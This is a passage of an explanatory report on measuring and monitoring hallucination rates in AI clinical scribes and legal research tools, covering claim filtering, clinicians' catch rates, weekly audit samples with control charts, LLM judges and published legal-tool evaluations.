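A reviewer with legal expertise labelled claims from a held-out set of questions, and the researchers chose the threshold for a target false-accept rate of 10%. The system's false-accept rate was 8.1%, compared with 14.7% when a language model decided directly which claims to accept. The system accepted 87.6% of claims and gave an opinion on 99% of questions. If no threshold meets the target, the system rejects every claim.

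The result is encouraging, but the score doesn't test whether a quotation supports its claim, and a claim can quote the Act perfectly while misreading it. The calibration and test questions also came from the same collection of 500, which researchers wrote from the text of the Act. Workers may ask vaguer questions or leave out important facts. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the calibration set was representative without checking. If the 10% limit applies to a share of accepted claims, basic conformal risk control doesn't guarantee it, because that share can rise with the threshold.

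### Measuring the rate after filtering

A hospital can't calculate the final error rate from the detector's sensitivity. If a detector catches 97% of ungrounded claims, the trial's rate of 1.5% would fall to about 0.05%, but this assumes that the detector catches real errors as often as planted ones and that the steps after detection add no new errors.

Corrections can break the second assumption. A system that changes "Prozac" to "Lexapro" might keep the dose the patient gave for Prozac, and a system that corrects a wrong date might replace it with another wrong date. Even merging the surviving claims into a paragraph can change their meaning, and Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for the merged text assumes that this step neither adds nor removes a claim. Any text a model writes after the check should therefore go through the same check.

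Deleting flagged claims creates omissions, because some of those claims are grounded. At the threshold of 0.85, the filter in the example removes 12% of the trial's grounded claims (709 claims, or about 3.5 per note). If one in 20 of these is an important fact, the filter omits about 35 important facts. Deletion can also leave a misleading fragment, such as an instruction to stop a drug without the condition that applied to it.

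The remaining errors may also be more serious than average, because the filter scores support and not harm. Suppose that 11 ungrounded claims remain in the nine notes that still contain one, and that six of them are major errors in different notes:

| Measure | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded claims | 1.5% (90 of 6,000) | 0.2% (11 of 5,212) |
| Notes with a major ungrounded claim | 6% (12 of 200) | 3% (6 of 200) |
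| Grounded claims lost | – | 709 |

The ungrounded-fact rate falls to about a seventh of its earlier value, but the share of notes with a major error only halves. Both figures are probably too favourable, because the hospital chose the threshold using the same 200 notes. The hospital should filter a new sample, have people check the released text against the transcripts, count omissions by the same rules as before, and then apply its release gate to the results. If the filter holds back whole notes, the report should include the number withheld, since the released notes may come mostly from easy consultations.

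The reviewers should not rely on the model that scored the claims, because it missed every error that remains. Bedi and colleagues tested a similar problem by adding mistakes to the calibration labels to match the scoring model's mistakes. In one set of discharge summaries, the share with an unmarked hallucination rose to 27%, above the 15% target.

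## Monitoring the rate after release

An AI scribe can get worse after it passes a release gate. The vendor may change the language model or the prompt, a clinic may move to noisier rooms, and doctors may read drafts less carefully as they get used to them. The usual safeguard is that a clinician reviews and signs every note. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training doctors to work with AI scribes, points out that this works only if the reviewer is good at finding errors and actually does the review. It argues that the published evidence addresses neither condition. A few small studies do address the first, with discouraging results.

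### How many errors clinicians catch

To measure a catch rate, researchers need a set of known errors, so that they can count how many the reviewers find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects several such results, including one from the experiment in which Bedi and colleagues tested marked summaries:

| Reviewers | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three clinicians | Find omissions in summaries, with the source alongside | Found 50.4% |
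| Twelve radiologists | Notice missing words that the rest of the text gives away | Found 42% to 92%, with a mean of 61.8% |
| Two physicians | Decide whether a note contains a wrong fact | Right for 69% and 81% of notes |

The first figure is probably too high for an ordinary clinic, because the three clinicians were co-authors of the study and had the source in front of them. The last row also gives reviewers credit for passing sound notes, so it is not a catch rate. None of these experiments tested how well reviewers catch ungrounded claims in a scribe's draft on a normal working day, but the earlier estimate of expected harm assumed that doctors miss 20% of major errors, which looks optimistic given these results.

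Studies of everyday use rarely start with a list of known errors, so their evidence is less direct. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, tried AI summaries of 100 hospital stays. Residents (doctors in training) changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of physicians' summaries, but senior doctors flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

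Clinicians reject some bad drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the replies that clinicians chose to use, compared with 0.69 overall. The researchers had expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtler errors of clinical reasoning. The figures describe drafts before editing, so they don't show how many errors reached patients. In an earlier study at Mass General Brigham, 7% of AI replies were judged unsafe if left unedited.

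### Why plausible errors get through

An invented "no chest pain" is easy to accept because doctors expect to find such denials in a note. To reject it, a doctor has to remember that nobody asked the patient about chest pain. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research by Luger and Sellen in which people often accepted fluent, confident output unless told to check it. According to the survey, automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on an automated system) is likely to be worse when people are short of time, overloaded or inexperienced.

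Time limits how carefully doctors can check a draft. A doctor who spends two minutes on a note with 30 claims has four seconds per claim, while the VeriFact clinicians needed about two and a half minutes per claim. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than they would spend writing their own. In such cases, a doctor can save time only by accepting more of the draft.

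Habit probably weakens the review further. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and 6% of drafts contain a major error, the doctor sees about one such draft a day. If a better scribe lowers the rate to 0.5%, the doctor sees one about every two working weeks, or once in 200 drafts. The doctor then has good reason to expect the next draft to be fine and may read it less carefully, which would offset some of the gain in accuracy.

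### Evidence from live use

Surveys measure what clinicians noticed and how they felt about it, while an audit that compares notes with their sources can reveal errors that everyone missed.

The best-known randomised trial of AI scribes used a survey to measure accuracy. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The main outcome, writing time over two months, fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group and did not change significantly with DAX. On a five-point scale of how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, the physicians' ratings averaged 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally".

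These survey answers can't be converted to an error rate, and a physician who overlooked every error would have reported none. Xi (2026) summarises the trial in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, writing that both scribes "continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies". That is a reasonable inference from the survey, but the wording makes it sound like an audit finding.

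A Mount Sinai preprint from August 2026 is closer to an audit. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied a tool that summarises patients' records within the Epic record system. The tool produced 706 summaries in seven hospitals and used, on average, only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. An automated detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small units and flagged 11.79% of those units as hallucinations, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

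Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts. The evidence is weaker than the number of units suggests, because the researchers validated the detector on only five summaries, where it agreed with physicians on 286 of 295 units. If all nine disagreements were false alarms and the same pattern held elsewhere, the real rate would be about 8.7%; if all nine were missed errors, about 14.8%. Five summaries are too few to establish either pattern. The rate applies to the tool's output before any clinician corrected it, and in a separate survey only 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool with little checking.

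A cohort study from September 2026 compared documentation time, note quality, and the experience of clinicians and patients before and after several hospital sites introduced an AI scribe. It found a lower documentation burden, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026), though other changes over the same period could have contributed. A rating of note quality can't replace an ungrounded-fact rate unless the raters check each claim against the recording, since a well-organised note can contain an invented finding.

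Audits are uncommon. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, describes a review of 52 scribe studies, of which only four were randomised trials and few included a formal accuracy check. Hospitals also expand scribe use without publishing an error rate. Metro South Health, an Australian health service, announced a rollout and reported that 92% of clinicians in the trial had less administrative work and 56% considered the scribe equal or better at documentation. All the published outcomes were survey results or time savings.

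A 2026 study of AI summaries of hospital stays concluded that such tools may carry "minimal safety risk". According to the study's title, quoted by epocrates (2026), physicians reported the safety outcomes, so the conclusion can depend on what they noticed.

### Why edits are a poor substitute for an audit

Vendors can count how many words clinicians change in each draft with almost no extra work. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, had editing data from 1,295 clinicians. At the VeriFact pace, checking 236,153 notes with 30 claims each would take about 295,000 hours. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers also commonly use the amount of editing to evaluate AI-drafted replies to patients.

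Doctors don't correct errors they don't notice, so if they become less careful, the number of edits falls and the scribe appears to improve. Edits also measure length and style more than accuracy. Changing "denied" to "reported" in a 300-word note corrects a dangerous error but alters only 0.3% of the words. A doctor who dislikes the scribe's style may rewrite half of an accurate note.

The outpatient pilot at the University of California, Davis illustrates both problems. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues compared editing data with physicians' own ratings of their drafts:

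| Specialty | Median share of words changed | Range of quality scores (4 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose and throat | 34.4% | 4.0 for every note |
| Internal medicine | 9.5% | 1.4 to 4.0 |
| Family practice | 8.3% | 1.8 to 4.0 |

The physicians who edited the most reported no errors. The first row includes only three physicians and fewer than 30 notes, so it may not be typical of the specialty. But across the pilot, the average share of words each physician changed also ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and 14.9% of the notes with editing data had no edits.

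Taylor and colleagues suggest that these data are better used to detect when physicians are checking less carefully. A rise in the share of unedited notes can be an early sign of this, and a hospital could then audit more notes from those physicians.

### A weekly sample with an alarm threshold

To measure the rate itself, a hospital needs people to check a random sample of notes against their sources. Suppose the hospital in the running example repeats its failed release test with 800 notes. The scribe again makes major ungrounded claims in 6% of drafts, but the larger sample narrows the interval enough for the scribe to pass. The hospital releases it for use with a doctor checking every draft. The clinic produces about 960 notes a week.

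Each week, a computer picks 50 consultations at random, and reviewers who did not write the notes check them by the same rule as before. The hospital plots the number of drafts with a major ungrounded claim on a *control chart*, a graph with a line marking the highest count that ordinary variation is likely to produce. The usual line is three standard deviations above the average:

**alarm line = *np* + 3 × √(*np*(1 − *p*))**

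With *n* = 50 and *p* = 0.06, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.68, so the line is at 8.04. Nine or more bad drafts in a week set off the alarm. If the true rate stays at 6%, this happens by chance about once in seven years. The size of the sample determines how quickly the chart detects a real change:

| Notes checked per week | Reviewing time | Alarm at | Average time to detect a doubling to 12% |
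|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 25 hours | 5 bad drafts | 12 weeks |
| 50 | About 60 hours | 9 bad drafts | 7 weeks |
| 100 | About 125 hours | 14 bad drafts | 3 weeks |

Seven weeks is slow, since the clinic would produce about 6,700 notes in that time. The hospital can add a second alarm that sounds when the total for the last four weeks reaches 23 bad drafts in 200 notes, a threshold set by the same formula. Four weeks after the rate doubles, that total has about a 62% chance of reaching 23, compared with a 45% chance that at least one of the four weekly counts has reached the weekly threshold.

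A control chart detects change, so a scribe whose rate was always too high would never set off the alarm. The hospital must therefore also compare the results with its release limit. Over 13 weeks it checks 650 notes, enough to repeat the original test.

Reviewers should check the draft and the signed note separately, because comparing the two gives the doctors' catch rate. Suppose 39 of the 650 drafts contain a major ungrounded claim and 15 of the signed notes still do. The doctors missed 38% of the bad drafts, with an interval of about 25% to 54%. The hospital set its 10% limit assuming they would miss 20%. At 38%, even though the scribe hasn't changed, the expected number of patients harmed rises from 30 a year to about 58, which is more than the 50 the hospital was willing to accept. To stay within 50, the hospital would have to lower the limit to about 5% or get doctors to catch more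 errors.

### A judge on every note

A language model judge can check all 960 notes each week and detect a change much sooner. The judge in the earlier example catches 80% of ungrounded claims and wrongly flags 1.5% of sound ones. If 1.5% of the week's 28,800 claims were ungrounded, it would flag about 770. The alarm threshold is about 900, which allows for errors that cluster within notes. If the ungrounded rate doubled to 3%, the judge would flag about 1,110 claims, so the hospital would almost certainly detect the increase within a week.

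But the judge's accuracy can change too. If new templates made the notes harder to check and the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of sound claims, the count would rise to about 1,055 with no change in the scribe's error rate. The omission detector in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* had a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, but it flagged 22.4% of real vendors' notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong.

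Replacing the judge's model can have just as large an effect. Given the same instructions, a GPT-family judge flagged 58.7% of notes with added or altered content, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 90.9%. Their reasoning settings differed, which may explain part of the gap. A hospital that changes its judge should run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and calculate a new alarm line.

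The weekly human sample can also keep the judge calibrated. Fifty notes provide about 1,500 labelled claims, which the hospital can use to recalculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity every quarter. The hospital still needs the human sample to measure omissions, because ordinary judges rarely detect them.

### Retesting after updates

In ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*, Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, who worked on the record-summary study, argues that hospitals should reassess models regularly because updates can change their performance. The weekly sample would detect a bad update only after patients had been exposed to it, so the hospital also keeps a fixed test set of 200 consultations, recorded with the patients' consent, and runs them through every new version of the model or prompt before it goes live.

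Testing each version on the same consultations makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that, across 200 consultations, the old version makes a major error in 12 notes and the new one in 20, and that eight consultations produce major errors with both. The new version has then fixed four notes and introduced major errors in 12 others. If the versions were equally good, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this unfavourable to the new version would occur only about 4% of the time. If each version were tested on a separate set of 200 consultations, the same totals would be weaker evidence, because a difference at least this unfavourable would occur about 7% of the time.

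Some notes will change even without an update. When the Mount Sinai researchers had the tool regenerate summaries, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. The hospital should therefore run the old version twice to measure how much its results vary.

The vendor should not have access to the test set, because it could tune the product to those consultations. The hospital also needs a contract that requires notice of every change, since a vendor can update a scribe on its own servers without the hospital knowing. A fixed test set won't reveal the effects of changes in the clinic, such as a new microphone or more patients who need an interpreter, so the hospital still needs the weekly sample.

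### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal a type of error that no reviewer thought to look for, but they can't provide a rate. Physicians used the scribes in about 15,000 visits in the trial by Lukac and colleagues, which recorded one mild adverse event. That is not good evidence that errors were rare or harmless, because someone has to notice an injury and connect it to a note before reporting it.

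A Duke University (2026) white paper on AI safety events points out that patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but that clinical AI tools are largely invisible to them. Hospitals could make reporting easier by telling patients when an AI scribe drafted their note and letting them read it. Reviewers should search for similar cases after each confirmed report. For example, if a patient reports that their note lists an allergy nobody mentioned, reviewers can check other notes for allergies that can't be heard on the recording.

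### When to restrict, roll back or withdraw

The hospital should decide on its responses before release, for the same reason that it fixes its limits beforehand. With a limit of 10% and the weekly sample of 50 notes, the rules could be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| 9 bad drafts in a week, or 23 in four weeks | Check another 50 notes from the same period and look for a cause |
| A new version does worse on the fixed test set | Keep the old version, or roll back to it |
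| One confirmed stop-class error, such as a wrong dose | Suspend the affected part of the note until a fix passes a new test |
| 51 to 79 bad drafts in 650 | Restrict the scribe to groups of consultations that still meet the limit |
| 80 or more bad drafts in 650, or a stop-class error that returns after a fix | Withdraw the scribe |

The numbers in the last two rows come from the 95% interval. With 50 or fewer bad drafts, the interval's upper end is below 10%, so the scribe still passes. With 80 or more, the lower end is above 10%, so the scribe is almost certainly over the limit. With 51 to 79, the scribe may or may not be over the limit, but it no longer meets the standard for release. If the doctors' catch rate forces a lower limit, the hospital has to recalculate both numbers.

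Withdrawing the whole scribe after one stop-class error would be too strict in routine use. At a rate of one in 1,000 notes, the scribe would make about 50 such errors a year at the clinic, and the weekly samples would have a 93% chance of catching at least one over the year. Doctors' own notes presumably contain some too. An error that returns after a fix is more serious, because it suggests that the vendor doesn't understand the cause.

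The hospital can roll back only if the vendor keeps the old version available, so the contract should require this. The hospital also needs a way for doctors to switch at short notice to writing notes without the scribe.

Switching off a faulty version doesn't remove its errors from patients' records, where other AI tools may repeat them. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested whether errors spread this way by adding AI-written content to older hospital records. Unsupported diagnostic suggestions passed into later AI summaries, and standard quality metrics did not detect them. The added content was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. A grounding check that uses the record as its source can't stop such errors from spreading, because it counts a summary that repeats them as grounded. The hospital should log which version drafted each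 note so that it can find and correct the affected notes.

### Keeping the sources

All these checks require the recording, but many scribe services delete it soon after the note is finished. They have good reason to, since a recording contains everything the patient said, including things that neither the patient nor the doctor wanted in the record. Lewis (2026), in *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box*, calls for rules on privacy and control of recordings before scribes become compulsory.

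Once the recording is gone, a reviewer has only the note and the doctor's memory. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians rated their own drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, when they could still remember much of it. Their memory would be little help in investigating an incident reported three months later. Keeping only the transcript protects privacy better than keeping the recording, but reviewers then can't detect speech-recognition errors that the note repeats.

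A hospital can keep fewer recordings by choosing the weekly sample at the time of the consultation. It would hold 50 of 960 recordings, about 5%, until the reviewers had finished, and delete the rest on the normal schedule. Doctors should not know which consultations are in the sample, or they may check those drafts more carefully. This sample is enough to measure the rate, but there is only about a 5% chance that the hospital ever set aside the recording of a particular incident. Holding every recording for 30 days would cover incidents that come to light quickly, but it would intrude more on privacy.

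Patients should be able to refuse to have their recordings kept. If many do, the sample may no longer represent the clinic's work, especially if refusals are more common in consultations about mental or sexual health. The hospital should report the number of refusals in each specialty alongside the rate. It has to settle these arrangements with the vendor before release, because it can't recover recordings that were deleted before an alarm went off.

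## Applying the measure to legal research and other fields

A legal research tool answers from a body of law that keeps growing and differs between courts, whereas a scribe works from a recording that no longer changes once the consultation ends. Most legal research tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search program finds relevant documents and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. An evaluator can check the answer against the retrieved passages or against the law that governs the question, and the two checks can give opposite results.

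In one test, a researcher asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, about abortion restrictions. The answer gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case that described the *Casey* standard and that no court had overturned. The answer was grounded in the cited text but wrong about the law. LexisNexis also showed a positive mark beside the cited case, indicating that it was still in good standing. A legal evaluator therefore has to specify a date and a jurisdiction as well as a set of documents.

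### Three errors in a citation

A legal claim usually has two parts, a statement of law and the authority cited for it. This allows three different errors:

| Error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | ChatGPT made up the cases that two lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Looking up the citation |
| Misstated authority | An AI answer cited *Doo v. Packwood* for the view that a ban on opening a grocery store might be unenforceable, but the court had reversed that finding | Reading the case |
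| Misattributed authority | An AI tool credited the *Bostock* opinion with a phrase from other cases that the opinion cites | Reading the case, then finding the right one |

The *Bostock* example comes from a lawyer's explanation of his own filing, quoted by Above the Law. The other cases still helped his argument, so his point was usable despite the wrong name.

A citation lookup catches only invented authorities, because it checks the citation against an index without checking the statement it is meant to support. The free service CourtListener checks citations against more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns that a match doesn't show that the case supports the point. A citation to *Doo v. Packwood* would pass the lookup. A hurried reader might also accept it after seeing the disputed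 finding in the opinion, because appeal courts describe the decisions they reverse.

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", a claim that can be true if every link leads to a real document. When researchers asked its tool for notable opinions by a fictitious judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real but obscure decision by another judge. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) argues that a real but irrelevant citation may be worse than an invented one because it gives the reader false confidence. One state's court rules now require filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

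Automated checking of the second requirement is still weak. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, running as an agent that could search for cases, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures describe the same flags, only about 41% of them were correct. All five models struggled with the subtler errors, and limited access to commercial legal databases hindered even the best agents.

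### The Stanford study of legal research tools

The most detailed public test of commercial tools is by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*. In spring 2024 they put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and to two products from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4 without access to any legal database. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose ones that the tools had already failed:

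| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | A question from a bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether a particular appeals court requires employers to help with a disabled worker's commute |
| False premise | 22 | A question that assumes a rule that doesn't exist |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a given opinion |

People with legal expertise scored each answer for correctness, then scored the correct answers for groundedness. The possible answers to "Does the Constitution protect a right to same-sex marriage?" show how the scores combine:

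| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not scored | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not scored | Incomplete |

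"Ungrounded" here covers only missing citations. A fourth expert relabelled 48 answers without seeing the original labels and matched them on 85.4% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.77.

The first three columns of figures below are the study's results. The last leaves out incomplete answers:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
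| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the legal research tools. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look equally safe by hallucination rate alone, but Ask Practical Law AI reached that rate by leaving most questions without a complete answer. SmartGuideline, the medical tool that withheld answers, had a similar pattern.

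These are rates per answer, so they depend on answer length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Westlaw had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, its rate per answer would have been about 26%, compared with 17% for Lexis+ AI. Its actual rate was 33%, so length probably explains only part of the gap. With 202 questions, the 95% interval for Westlaw's rate runs from about 27% to 40%.

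The headline rates also combine false statements of law with correct statements that cite the wrong authority. Because Magesh and colleagues scored groundedness only for correct answers, their results can't show what share of all citations failed to support the text.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, and authorities that didn't apply to the question contributed to 38%. A check against the retrieved passages could miss many of these errors. Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but misread them, and 61% of its hallucinations involved reasoning errors. In one answer, it presented a defendant's announcement as the court's ruling. The legal tools handled false premises comparatively well, unlike the medical models that accepted planted details, although Ask Practical Law AI did so mostly by refusing to answer.

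### The vendors' objections

The study's first version, from May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into primary law, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. The Stanford team replied that the company had refused its requests for access to the Westlaw tool (Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

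Thomson Reuters then argued that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. In the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements, accuracy was about 90%. According to Lerner, a legal technology reporter, LexisNexis complained that nobody had contacted it beforehand and said its internal research showed a lower hallucination rate. LexisNexis also publicised the study's finding that its tool outperformed its rival's.

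Magesh and colleagues respond that they never meant to estimate the error rate in everyday use, since only the vendors know what customers ask. The study tested whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as the marketing suggested. Their evidence that it had not is convincing, because errors appeared in every category, including ordinary bar exam questions.

The vendors are right that a law firm shouldn't expect a rate of 33%. But the mix of questions can't easily explain the gap between Westlaw's measured accuracy of 42% and the 90% Thomson Reuters reported. About 85 of Westlaw's 202 answers were accurate. Removing all 52 questions about false premises and factual recall would leave 150, so accuracy could be at most 57%, even if none of the removed answers was accurate. Counting incomplete answers as accurate would raise the original 42% only to 67%. Thomson Reuters' statement doesn't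 include its questions or grades, so outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from easier questions and how much from more lenient grading.

### Newer evaluations

These 2024 results are a poor guide to current products. In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI ran a comparison called *VLAIR*, using 200 US legal research questions from law firms. It covered three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average for the quality of their citations. Overall, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers scored 69%, partly because the lawyers wrote shorter answers that left out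 points on the marking scheme.

With an accuracy score of 80%, more than 20% of the answers may contain errors, because graders gave each answer up to three points, and an answer with the right conclusion but some factual errors or omissions could earn two. If every answer earned either three points or none, 20% of them would be faulty, but if every answer earned either three or two, 60% would be.

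The published results may also make the field look better than it is, because Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The comparison includes neither Westlaw nor Lexis, so it can't show whether their rates have improved since 2024.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall steadily over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1. Hicks describes research from the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions courts had set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to concede. A citation lookup would not have caught either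 fault, because the cases were real.

### Why a count of court cases is not a rate

Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented citations and similar content. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

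Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but the count alone can't establish either point. To turn it into an error rate, somebody would need two more numbers:

**share of AI-assisted filings with an error = recorded cases ÷ (AI-assisted filings × share of bad filings that courts notice and record)**

Suppose a country has 1,000 recorded cases. If people used AI for a million filings and the courts recorded half of the bad filings, the rate is 0.2%. If people used AI for 100,000 filings and the courts recorded a tenth of the bad ones, the rate is 10%.

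Nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Stanford researchers found that one detection program flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. After calibrating their method on filings from Charlotin's database, they estimated that more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined there showed signs of AI drafting (Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*). The estimate doesn't cover other types of filings or other counties.

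*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, divides about 955 documented US cases by the 40 million cases filed since 2023, or one in roughly 41,000. The denominator includes cases in which nobody used AI, so the result can't measure the reliability of AI-assisted filings. Clio cautions that the true number of errors is almost certainly higher, because the count includes only those that somebody caught.

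Judges miss some errors. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) reports that a Georgia court issued an order that appeared to rely on fake citations, which went unnoticed until an appeals panel cancelled the order. The share of errors that courts notice may also be falling. In February, a federal appeals court observed that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law, which are harder to spot than a nonexistent case (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A shift from invented to misstated authorities would lower the count of detected errors even if the number of bad filings stayed the same.

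### News answers and financial analysis

Researchers have also measured errors in AI answers about the news and about companies' accounts. Each field needs its own source and its own list of major errors:

| Field | Source | Examples of major errors | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | The law in force at a given place and date | An overruled case on the decisive point | A lawyer with access to the cases |
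| News answers | The cited articles, and the facts on the day of the question | An invented quotation, or a false accusation against a named person | A journalist, ideally from the cited outlet |
| Financial analysis | A company's published accounts | The wrong year, currency or unit | An analyst, with software to repeat the calculations |

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. A test of accuracy alone would have missed many of these problems.

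The 45% is a share of answers and includes faults such as missing context, so it is not an ungrounded-fact rate. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the versions they tested are now old. But their journalists were well placed to recognise distortions of their own reporting. News also changes quickly, and some assistants still named Francis as pope after his death. An old article could support that answer, much as an old decision can support an overruled legal standard.

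In financial analysis, *FinanceBench* (2023) tested language models on questions about public companies, using the companies' own filings as evidence. GPT-4-Turbo with a search system answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of a sample of 150 questions. The model is long out of date, and the figure combines wrong answers with refusals, which are usually less dangerous.

Financial answers also contain many numbers that don't appear in the source. For example, the accounts may list profit and revenue but not the profit margin. The medical rule of accepting calculations from values in the source works here too, if the reviewer checks the inputs and repeats the arithmetic.

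### What a law firm could reuse

A law firm could test a research tool much as the hospital tests its scribe. It would draw questions from its own past work, which would answer the vendors' objection about unrealistic questions. It could treat each statement of law and the authority cited for it as one unit. Two lawyers would check each unit by a written rule, and the firm would report their agreement and a confidence interval based on resampling whole answers.

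The firm needs its own source, harm grades and limits, not the hospital's. Its rule has to specify the court and the date for each question, and whether a decision from another state counts as support. It also has to grade harm by the effect on a client's case, from a wrong page number, which takes a few minutes to correct, to an overruled case on the decisive point, which could lose the lawsuit.

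The limit for invented authorities can be zero, and the firm can enforce it without sampling because software can look up every citation before an answer reaches a lawyer. A hospital has no comparable index of everything patients have said. A person still has to check for misstated and misattributed authorities, so the limit for those depends on who will use the answers. A rate that is tolerable for lawyers who open every cited case would be too high for a public chatbot. Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people who represented themselves and had no lawyer to check the answer.
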